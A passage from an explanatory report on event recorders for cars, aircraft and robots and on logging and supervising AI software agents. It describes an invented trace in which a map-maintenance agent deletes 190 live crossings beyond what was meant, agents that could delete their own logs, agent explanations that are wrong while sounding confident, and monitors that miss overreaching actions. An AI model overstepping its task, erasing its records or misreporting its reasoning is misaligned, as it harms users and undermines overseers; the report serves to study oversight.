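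Those reasons explain why control changed, but not why the software took a particular path. If it steers towards a concrete barrier without requesting help or detecting a fault, the log may show only that the software was on.

China's mandatory standard GB 44497, published in 2024 and in effect since January 2026, goes further by requiring data from the period around a collision as well as a list of events. The UN forum that adopted Regulation 157 has drafted a general regulation on automated driving that includes data storage requirements, and planned to vote on it in June 2026.

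Most robots have no equivalent rule. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, two British researchers, argued in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". In 2022, they and two colleagues published a first draft of a standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people. They call the box "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one.

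In the design by Winfield and colleagues, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The recorder numbers its records from 1 to *n*, then starts again at 1. It has separate fields for the position a motor was told to reach and the position it actually reached, whereas the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve.

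The draft also has a field for "robot decision code and reason". For the delivery robot at the kerb, it might contain a code for "stop" and the text "step too high for wheels". Most car recorders lack such an entry, but the draft makes it optional, along with the fields for motors, cameras and every other sensor. To comply, a record needs only dates, times, record sizes and a checksum.

Requiring systems to record a reason would not always produce a reliable one. Software that follows written rules can save the rule it applied, but a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands may have no such rule. Any explanation that another program produces for it could be wrong. A more dependable record would include the exact inputs and the software version, so that engineers could run the same software again and change one input at a time. Saving those inputs would again mean storing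 450 gigabytes of video per camera. AI agents that work mainly in text leave much smaller records, although their written reasons could also be wrong.

### Jeju Air Flight 2216

On 29 December 2024, a Boeing 737-800 approached Muan airport in South Korea with 181 people on board. According to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025), the control tower warned the crew about birds at 08:57:50, and both flight recorders stopped exactly one minute later, when the aircraft was at 498 feet and flying at 161 knots.

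Six seconds later, the crew declared an emergency because of a bird strike. They turned back to approach the runway from the opposite direction. The aircraft landed with its wheels up, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment at 09:02:57. Two cabin crew survived and 179 people died. The recorders contained nothing from the last four minutes and seven seconds.

The preliminary report does not explain why the recorders stopped. According to Claims Journal (2025), the authorities suspected that both engines had shut down, which would have removed almost all electrical power. The voice recorder on this type of aircraft normally runs on power from the second engine's generator, as Aviacionline explains. If that fails, the recorder can draw power from other sources, including the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity. A South Korean official told lawmakers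 that the pilot might not have switched that unit on.

The recorders depended on the engines whose failure they were meant to document, a weakness similar to that of the Royal Majesty's position alarm.

A battery would have kept the voice recorder running through the gap, since such batteries last about ten minutes, more than twice the gap's length. Investigators would then have heard the crew, but they would still have had no engine readings or control positions, because these batteries do not power the flight data recorder.

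Two requirements to have the backup took effect just too late to cover this aircraft. American regulators made it compulsory on new aircraft from April 2010, but Boeing had delivered this one in September 2009. The Korea Times (2025) reported that South Korea's requirement covers aircraft brought into the country from January 2018. Jeju Air had leased this one in February 2017.

The NTSB had first recommended independent power for voice recorders in the late 1990s and wanted older aircraft to have it too. The Federal Aviation Administration judged refitting them too expensive, and the NTSB later accepted this. In Asia Business Daily's *Black box storage becomes difficult when both engines fail*, one commentator argues that an aircraft like this one needs other equipment replaced before an added battery can power the recorder.

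That makes the cost objection more serious, but many aircraft are involved. Claims Journal counted more than 1,800 passenger 737s built before 2010 and still flying. Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Implementation of Auxiliary Power Units for Black Boxes* reports that the South Korean ministry responded to the crash by requiring backup power on aircraft that airlines newly introduce. The requirement does not cover the older fleet.

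Investigators still learned a good deal without the missing minutes. They found feathers and blood from Baikal teals, a kind of duck, in both engines. *Jeju Air jet in deadly crash* (Paik, 2026) reports that they estimated the aircraft's landing speed at about 374 km/h. According to The Korea Herald's *Land Ministry admits safety lapse in Jeju Air crash*, a simulation for the investigation board indicated that everyone would probably have survived if the concrete mound at the end of the runway had been absent or had broken on impact.

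The recording would have been most useful for explaining why the aircraft landed with its wheels up. Claims Journal wrote that the pilot did not extend the landing gear, while The Korea Herald wrote that the bird strike had disabled it. A few seconds of recorded conversation might have shown which account was right, and so whether to look for a remedy in training or in design.

### Overwritten and missed events

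A violent crash usually stops a recorder and preserves its contents, but after a less serious event the recorder may keep running and record over them. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency. A 25-hour recorder gives staff about a day to cut the power before the recording is lost.

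A robot's recorder can also overwrite old data, and much sooner. If an ethical black box has room for 10,000 records and the robot writes one every second, it starts overwriting them after less than three hours. If a complaint arrives the next morning, the relevant records will be gone unless somebody has already copied them.

A recorder can also miss a crash because the impact doesn't trigger it. Part 563's threshold works for a collision with another car, but a pedestrian is too light to slow a car by much. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram person at 63 km/h, the speed of the impact in Tempe, it loses only about 2.4 km/h even if it carries the person along. That is well short of the 8 km/h needed to start a recording. Several safety groups and insurers supported the longer recording period but also asked NHTSA for other changes, such as a trigger that would cover crashes with pedestrians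 and cyclists.

A recorder triggered only by collisions would have saved no data when a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. A recorder for driverless vehicles could also start when the vehicle stops for too long, requests help or loses its connection. Some aircraft have a simpler solution, a cockpit button that the crew can press to mark the recording when they notice something odd. Remote assistants could have a similar button at little cost.

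Sometimes there is no data to retrieve because nobody arranged to collect any. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, sent no data during its final descent in 1999.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Data can also survive a crash but remain inaccessible. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator.

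Within minutes, the car sent Tesla video and other data about the crash, then deleted its own copy. The families' lawyers asked for the data, but Tesla said for years that it did not have it. The lawyers then hired a specialist who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, including evidence of the upload. They accused Tesla of hiding the data. Tesla denied doing so deliberately and blamed mistakes in handling the request.

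In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury heard about the data but was also ruling on Autopilot's design and marketing, so it is unclear how much the missing file influenced the verdict.

The case shows a limit of Part 563, which gives investigators a way to read speed and braking data but no equivalent right to the files of a driver-assistance computer. Those files are often in a format that only the manufacturer can interpret, and the manufacturer may also be the defendant. In aviation, a government investigator rather than the manufacturer takes charge of the flight recorders after an accident.

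Regulators could narrow the gap by requiring the vehicle to keep a locked copy after it uploads one, and a published format for the most important fields. Winfield and colleagues propose an open format for robots. Their checksum would reveal accidental damage to a record but would not stop a forger, because it is not cryptographic and anyone who alters the record could calculate a new one. A digital signature, made with a secret key that the forger does not have, would protect the record better.

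### Privacy and cost

Recorders also collect evidence about people, which worried airline pilots early on. A 1963 American patent application for a cockpit sound recorder included a switch that let the pilot erase the tape after a safe flight. Car recorders store a driver's speed, braking and seat-belt use, all of which an insurer or prosecutor might want. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) reports that one member of the public who commented on the agency's rule asked for clear limits on third-party access.

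In the United States, under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent, a court order or another of the listed exceptions to obtain it. The recorder's design also limits what the data can reveal about the driver. Part 563 covers neither sound nor video, and the circular buffer overwrites nearly all the driving data it records.

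These protections weaken as recorders become more useful for investigating software. A social robot in a care home might need to save camera images and speech so that investigators can work out why it moved towards a resident, who may not be able to give meaningful consent. It would help to delete the data after a short time and to keep it encrypted until an authorised investigator needs it. A group from the IEEE, an engineers' association, recommended to NHTSA that digital keys protect car data, so that a thief or rival with access to the car's diagnostic port could not read or delete the record. Encryption protects drivers from strangers, but not necessarily from the car's manufacturer, which was the other party to the dispute in Benavides.

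On cost, NHTSA calculated that the seven signals would need about 1.3 kilobytes of extra memory for each crash, and that a larger capacitor would add about two cents. General Motors replied that its latest recorder tracked 46 signals and would need 11 times as much memory if it sampled them all at the new rate. NHTSA pointed out that the rule doesn't require the new rate for all 46.

Parts account for only some of the expense. Suppliers told the regulator that changing the recorder means retesting the airbag module that contains it, with separate 18-month stages for software, delivery and certification. SAE also complained that no crash-test facility was long enough for a car to drive at test speed for 20 seconds. NHTSA answered that the car could idle for most of that time before accelerating.

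The manufacturers had a strong bargaining point because Part 563 applies only to cars whose makers choose to fit a recorder. About 99.5 per cent of new light vehicles had one by the 2021 model year, but car makers warned that a tight deadline might force some of them to switch recorders off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which favoured the longer recording, shared that concern and supported more time. Europe avoids this problem because it has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

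NHTSA first set a deadline of September 2027. In May 2026 it relented and adopted a gradual schedule, under which a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028 and all from September 2031. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that most of the work was a software update and that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set.

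## Logging and supervising AI software agents

Designers of event recorders limit what the devices save because video takes up a lot of memory. Software agents work mostly in text, so their operators can keep nearly everything. A software agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools, such as a file editor or a database, and produces text that requests one of them. An ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

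The model in an AI agent only produces text. An ordinary program makes any change to a file, a bank account or a map, so that program is a good place to record actions, ask for approval and block anything dangerous.

### What a trace should hold

A trace is the linked record of one task done by a software agent. Each entry has a time, a task number and a reference to the entry that led to it, so an investigator can follow the work even if one agent passes part of it to another.

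Suppose a delivery-robot company uses an agent to maintain its maps. One afternoon in March, an employee, Okafor, asks it to remove some old test data. The next morning, robots are making long detours around usable crossings. The invented trace below shows what happened.

| Time | Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Instruction | "Delete the old test crossings" | What did the person ask for? |
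| 14:02:10 | Identity and permissions | Started by Okafor; can edit the test map and the live map | Who started the task, and what could the agent change? |
| 14:02:10 | Model version | Version 3.2, settings of 1 March | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? |
| 14:02:19 | Model output | Plan to delete crossings with no trips in 90 days | How did the request turn into an action? |
| 14:02:24 | Tool call | Search both maps for such crossings | What did the agent do? |
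| 14:02:25 | Result | 212 found, 190 of them in the live map | What information did the model receive? |
| 14:02:31 | Human approval | Okafor approved "Delete 212 records?" after two seconds | Who agreed, and to what? |
| 14:02:32 | Tool call | Delete 212 records | Which action did the harm? |
| 14:02:33 | Result | 212 deleted, with a list | What do staff need to restore? |

The instruction did not explain how to recognise a test crossing, and the model's plan treated crossings that no robot had used for 90 days as test crossings. Most of those were real crossings that had been under snow. The agent also had permission to edit the live map, which the job didn't require. Without those two log entries, the company would have to guess whether to fix the instruction, the permissions or both.

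The approval entry is useful because it preserves the wording of the prompt, which never mentioned the live map. If the entry recorded only that Okafor had approved the deletion, she would appear to have agreed to remove 190 crossings from that map. However, she approved it in two seconds, which suggests that she did not look into it. The log recorded the deletion within a second, but it went undetected for about 18 hours because nobody was monitoring the log.

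Running the same model version again on the same inputs may produce a different output, because models usually generate text partly at random. Engineers therefore need the saved outputs to establish what happened, though they can use repeated runs to estimate how often it is likely to happen again.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is worth keeping, but it is an incomplete record of why the model acted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that auditors need methods beyond reading it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who estimated that about 10 per cent of the agent's explanations were wrong and added that it always sounded confident. Tool calls and results are more reliable evidence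 because the program that runs the tools records them.

A full trace puts privacy at risk because it copies whatever the agent read, including customers' addresses and any passwords in the files. The logging program should therefore remove secrets before it stores an entry.

### Protecting the trace

An agent that can delete its own log might do so when told only to free some disk space. The program that runs the agent's tools should therefore send each log entry to separate storage that the agent's account cannot alter. It should also record each tool call before running it. If the computer then crashes, the log will contain a call with no result, and engineers will at least know where to look.

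People can alter logs too, and chained hashes make this detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. In a chained log, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its code, *H* is the hash function and the plus sign joins the two texts. If someone at the robot company later edits the seventh entry to make it look as if the prompt mentioned the live map, an auditor who recalculates the seventh code will get a different result from the stored one. If the forger replaces that code as well, the eighth no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

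A forger with access to the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every hash from that point on. To guard against this, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. That copy also reveals whether anyone has cut entries off the end, which would leave the rest of the chain consistent. However, chained hashes cannot reveal an action the program never logged, or an entry that was false when the program wrote it.

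### Approval before each action

An operator can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or have software check the actions and flag some for human review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. The smallest role is observer, followed by approver.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so requiring a person's consent before an agent acts may be less safe than it appears. The figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them.

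In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own code, but that would not explain the fall in the rate.

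Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the same agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent present related completed changes for review in a single batch. Okafor might have noticed the mistake if she had seen a list of crossings and the name of the map.

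### Interrupting a running agent

Users can also let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to find out how often they do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in this study, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

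Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up early, and they may set harder tasks. Most interruptions have little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent, and another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

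The typical step lasts about 45 seconds, short enough to watch easily. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of steps grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching. Complex tasks also get less supervision. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 67 per cent of tool calls on complex tasks had some human oversight, compared with 87 per cent on simple ones.

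Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they work with agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent as it ran, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that the developers monitored agents so little because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so the findings may not apply to agents that run for hours.

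Some developers also found it unreliable to correct an agent partway through. One reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the instruction and start again because it would not get back on track. Stopping can also cause harm, because an agent stopped halfway through a deletion leaves the map only partly changed. Software can have an equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition if it makes related changes together and cancels all of them when someone stops the task.

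### Automated monitors

An automated monitor checks each proposed action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a monitor, called auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that if no user is present, the program shuts the agent down.

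The monitor blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, six more than the monitor alone. The experiment therefore showed almost no synergy, which Gaube and colleagues describe as the most demanding aim of oversight, where a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone.

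The monitor performed worse on real cases. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the monitor missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A person reading a trace can make the same mistake when the user's instruction is vague.

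Just 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions triggered false alarms. Even so, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified. That proportion of false alarms would soon exhaust a human operator, but here a false alarm usually means only that the agent has to try again.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

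OpenAI has extended monitoring to every external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. The company treats monitoring as a second layer of protection behind the model's training, and acknowledges that it takes significant computing power.

### Reviewing the finished work

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did most of their oversight before and after the agent ran. Beforehand, they planned the work with the agent, split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, and set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Afterwards, they reviewed the result, which was the form of oversight they discussed most.

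Review was hard because they had not written the code. One developer spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a different font size. If a reviewer asked for a correction, the agent might alter other parts of the code as well, so the reviewer had to read everything again. One participant still read and approved every line of serious work. Others relied on four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
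- They accepted code that passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The first three shortcuts are reasonable up to a point, since an agent saves no time if checking its work takes as long as doing it. Several developers recognised that test results are only as reliable as the tests. The fourth is harder to defend because it relaxes the check where the reviewer is least likely to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The interviews do not show how many errors reviewers missed by taking these shortcuts.

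Mitchell and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the interview study, argue that agents make overseers worse at overseeing. Their argument rests partly on a mechanism that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers often train models on people's reactions and may count an approval as a success. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could favour models that produce more of it, which would make the next review even shallower. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

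Anthropic's experiment supports part of the argument. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, which fits fatigue or habit within a session. It does not show that they lost any skill, and their attention might have recovered after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, for evidence of lasting effects. They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that an agent takes actions somebody has to authorise, whereas a search engine returns results for people to judge.

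The paper's remedies include having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, do some of the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. This would measure oversight directly, much as Anthropic's false prompt did. But it is workplace surveillance, and the paper warns that an employer could reuse the results to assess staff.

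### Logs in the code that agents write

Besides leaving its own trace, a coding agent affects what the software it writes will record. That software needs instructions to log events, or the people who run it will have no logs to consult when it fails. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source projects (*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, 2026). A pull request is a set of proposed changes that others can review before it is added to the project.

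Agents changed logging statements in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did in 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes (58.4 per cent), and in a larger share in 29. The gap in a typical project was modest, at about 16 per cent. Agents logged errors much as people did, but in about a quarter of the projects they used fewer messages about normal operation, which help engineers work out what a program was doing before an error.

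Asking for logs made little difference. Of the 1,308 agent pull requests with visible instructions, only 61 (4.7 per cent) had instructions about logging. The headline finding that agents fail to comply 67 per cent of the time is based on just 15 requests in task descriptions, of which agents met five. With so few requests, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 85 per cent. Standing instruction files asked for more logs in another 36 cases, and agents complied in three, though some agents may never have received the file. The study also covers models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

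After an agent wrote the first version of a pull request, people made 72.5 per cent of the later changes to its logging. Ouatiti and colleagues call these people "silent janitors" because they usually fixed the logs without commenting on them. In human pull requests, people made 99.5 per cent of such changes. They also revised the logging in a slightly larger share of human pull requests (82 per cent) than of agent ones (77 per cent). Agents have not relieved people of this work, but the comparison gives no sign that they have added to it.

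The researchers recommend automatic checks that reject code without the required logging. These would work even if an agent ignored its instructions or a reviewer forgot to look. A simple check can confirm that a log message exists, but not that it is useful.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components in regulated products. These requirements would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that edits a robot company's maps.

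| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer) | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority to act; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

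Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification. The six-month minimum for keeping logs, which other laws can change, may be too short, for example if a rejected applicant learns of a possible error a year later.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the drivers who crashed in the experiment by Victor and colleagues knew they were responsible. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but do not address whether they realistically can. A prompt before every action may meet the requirement only in appearance, since Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw.

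The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay gives standards bodies more time to supply the missing detail. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only logging. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until then, developers have to decide for themselves whether a log should include, for example, the exact wording of an approval prompt.

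## How records and incident reports lead to corrections

A trace or crash recording leads to a correction only after somebody finds it, works out what went wrong and changes the system. Suppose a delivery robot tips over on a sloping driveway at dusk. The record of the fall has to go through six steps before the company can know that other robots are safer.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
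|---|---|---|
| Detection | The tilt sensor marks the fall in the log | A passer-by lifts the robot before the software registers a fall |
| Report | The remote operator files the video and location | The operator expects blame and just sends someone to collect the robot |
| Triage | An engineer notices nine similar falls that month | Staff file the nine falls under different headings |
| Cause | A replay shows that the software underestimates slopes in poor light | The engineer settles for wet leaves, the first plausible cause |
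| Fix | New software slows the robot on slopes | The slower robot now blocks the driveway |
| Check | Staff compare falls per 1,000 driveways before and after | Staff count only falls, which drop because winter trips are fewer |

If each of the six steps worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 53 per cent of faults would lead to a correction that someone had checked (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Better recorders would improve only the first step.

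### Flight data and confidential reports

Airlines have decades of practice at finding faults before they cause an accident. In flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), known in most countries as flight data monitoring, an airline collects measurements from ordinary flights and uses software to search them for exceedances, such as an approach that was too fast. One fast approach may be a pilot's slip, but if dozens of crews are too fast at the same point before the same runway, the airline has reason to suspect the procedure. It can then change the procedure and count the exceedances again.

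International rules make this monitoring compulsory for large airliners, but in the United States it is voluntary, and its spread was slowed by pilots' distrust of those who would see the data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has therefore promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Many airlines let only a gatekeeper, often a pilot from the union, match a flight's data to its crew.

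Flight data seldom show what the crew of an aircraft misunderstood, so the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects that information from the people involved. A crash in December 1974 led to its creation. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning on to TWA.

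The FAA began collecting confidential reports in 1975 but soon decided that people would be more willing to report to an agency that could not suspend their licences. NASA has run the system since 1976. Its analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, remove identifying information, and add the report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

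It is hard to say how many lives all this has saved. A joint team of American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators credits its safety programme with cutting the risk of death on commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. But better ground-proximity warnings and training spread during the same years, so the figure does not measure the effect of flight data or confidential reports alone. ASRS reports cannot be used to calculate accident rates either, because reporting is voluntary and a rise in reports may reflect more danger or more trust in the system.

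Car makers have had less reason to look for defects. In his *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, describes a "useful fiction" that a vehicle is safe for its whole life once it goes on sale. Any defect is then an unwelcome surprise, and companies tend to deny or play down the evidence to avoid a recall. Koopman wants them to treat incident reports from the field as a normal part of daily work.

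### Crash reports to NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. IIHS's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes it as the only national crash-reporting rule for such vehicles.

A crash counts if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could classify a crash as human driving because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. For automated driving systems, NHTSA also requires one of several outcomes, including a death, an airbag deployment, a tow or an injury that sends someone to hospital by ambulance. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist also counts. The list for Level 2 systems is shorter.

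NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened several of these duties from 16 June 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and no longer have to file a follow-up report after ten days. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, for automated driving systems, this report now covers property damage only above about $1,000. Under NHTSA's Federal Register notice, companies need not file in months without a crash, and need not repeat another company's report unless they have different information.

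A five-day deadline may produce a more accurate first report, and duplicate reports were not useful. Dropping the empty monthly report is riskier, because NHTSA can no longer distinguish a company with no crashes from one that failed to report them. A report filed within five days can still arrive early enough to be useful. A Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo filed its report on 28 January, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

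The order's totals are a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, that one crash may appear several times, and that the totals are not adjusted for the number of vehicles a company has or how far they drive. Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. In the first data NHTSA released, the most common source was telematics, data that a car sends to its maker by radio, according to Traffic Technology Today. A maker with good telematics may therefore look more dangerous than a competitor that does not find out about its crashes.

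*CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, by the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, says that Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of another in Philadelphia when NTSB investigators called a month afterwards. Consumer Reports wants any carmaker that has the technology to monitor its cars to be required to find such crashes. Its *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the 2025 amendment for doing little about underreporting.

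Tesla collects more data from its cars than most makers, but NHTSA still found large gaps in that data when it closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. A crashed Tesla could send data only if it had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly received data only when an airbag or another explosive restraint had fired. Airbags deploy in about 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record, so a company that learned of only those would miss more than four in five. NHTSA concluded that Tesla did not know about every crash involving Autopilot, even among severe ones.

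Crash reports filed with NHTSA could still be of little use to others if their details were withheld. Tesla asked the agency to redact its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so the public could see that a car had hit a fixed object but not that a remote employee had been driving it. The descriptions became public in May 2026. Engadget reports that they include two crashes during remote driving, two in which a robotaxi clipped another vehicle's mirror, and one in which a robotaxi hit a dog. An engineer would look for the cause of each kind of crash in a different place. If the descriptions had been public from the start, Tesla's competitors could have used the remote-driving cases to check their own controls months earlier.

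### California's disengagement reports

California has also counted events that don't end in a crash. For about a decade, companies testing automated cars on its roads had to report every disengagement, meaning a switch to manual driving because the technology failed or the test driver needed to take over for safety. They also reported their mileage, so journalists and investors could calculate miles per disengagement and rank the companies.

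The rankings were misleading. A car that disengages once in 10,000 miles of quiet suburb may be worse than one that does so once in 1,000 miles of city centre. A cautious test driver who takes over early also makes the company's figure worse, so managers have a reason to discourage this caution even though it keeps testing safe. The reports also covered only testing, which left out commercial services with no driver to take over.

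The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed a replacement in April 2025 that would cover hard braking, cars that get stuck in the road, and system failures that affect driving. The category for stuck cars suits driverless fleets much better, since it would include cars that stop at dark junctions during a power cut. Hard braking is more difficult to interpret, because the same figure may reflect poor prediction or a quick response to a child in the road.

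### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

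The car recorded all of this, and Cruise's staff quickly found the recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the day after the crash. At meetings with regulators, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor connection, but did not mention the dragging. They intended regulators to learn of it from the video. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. Cruise also omitted the dragging from the written reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash.

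The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. These penalties were small compared with the loss of its permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

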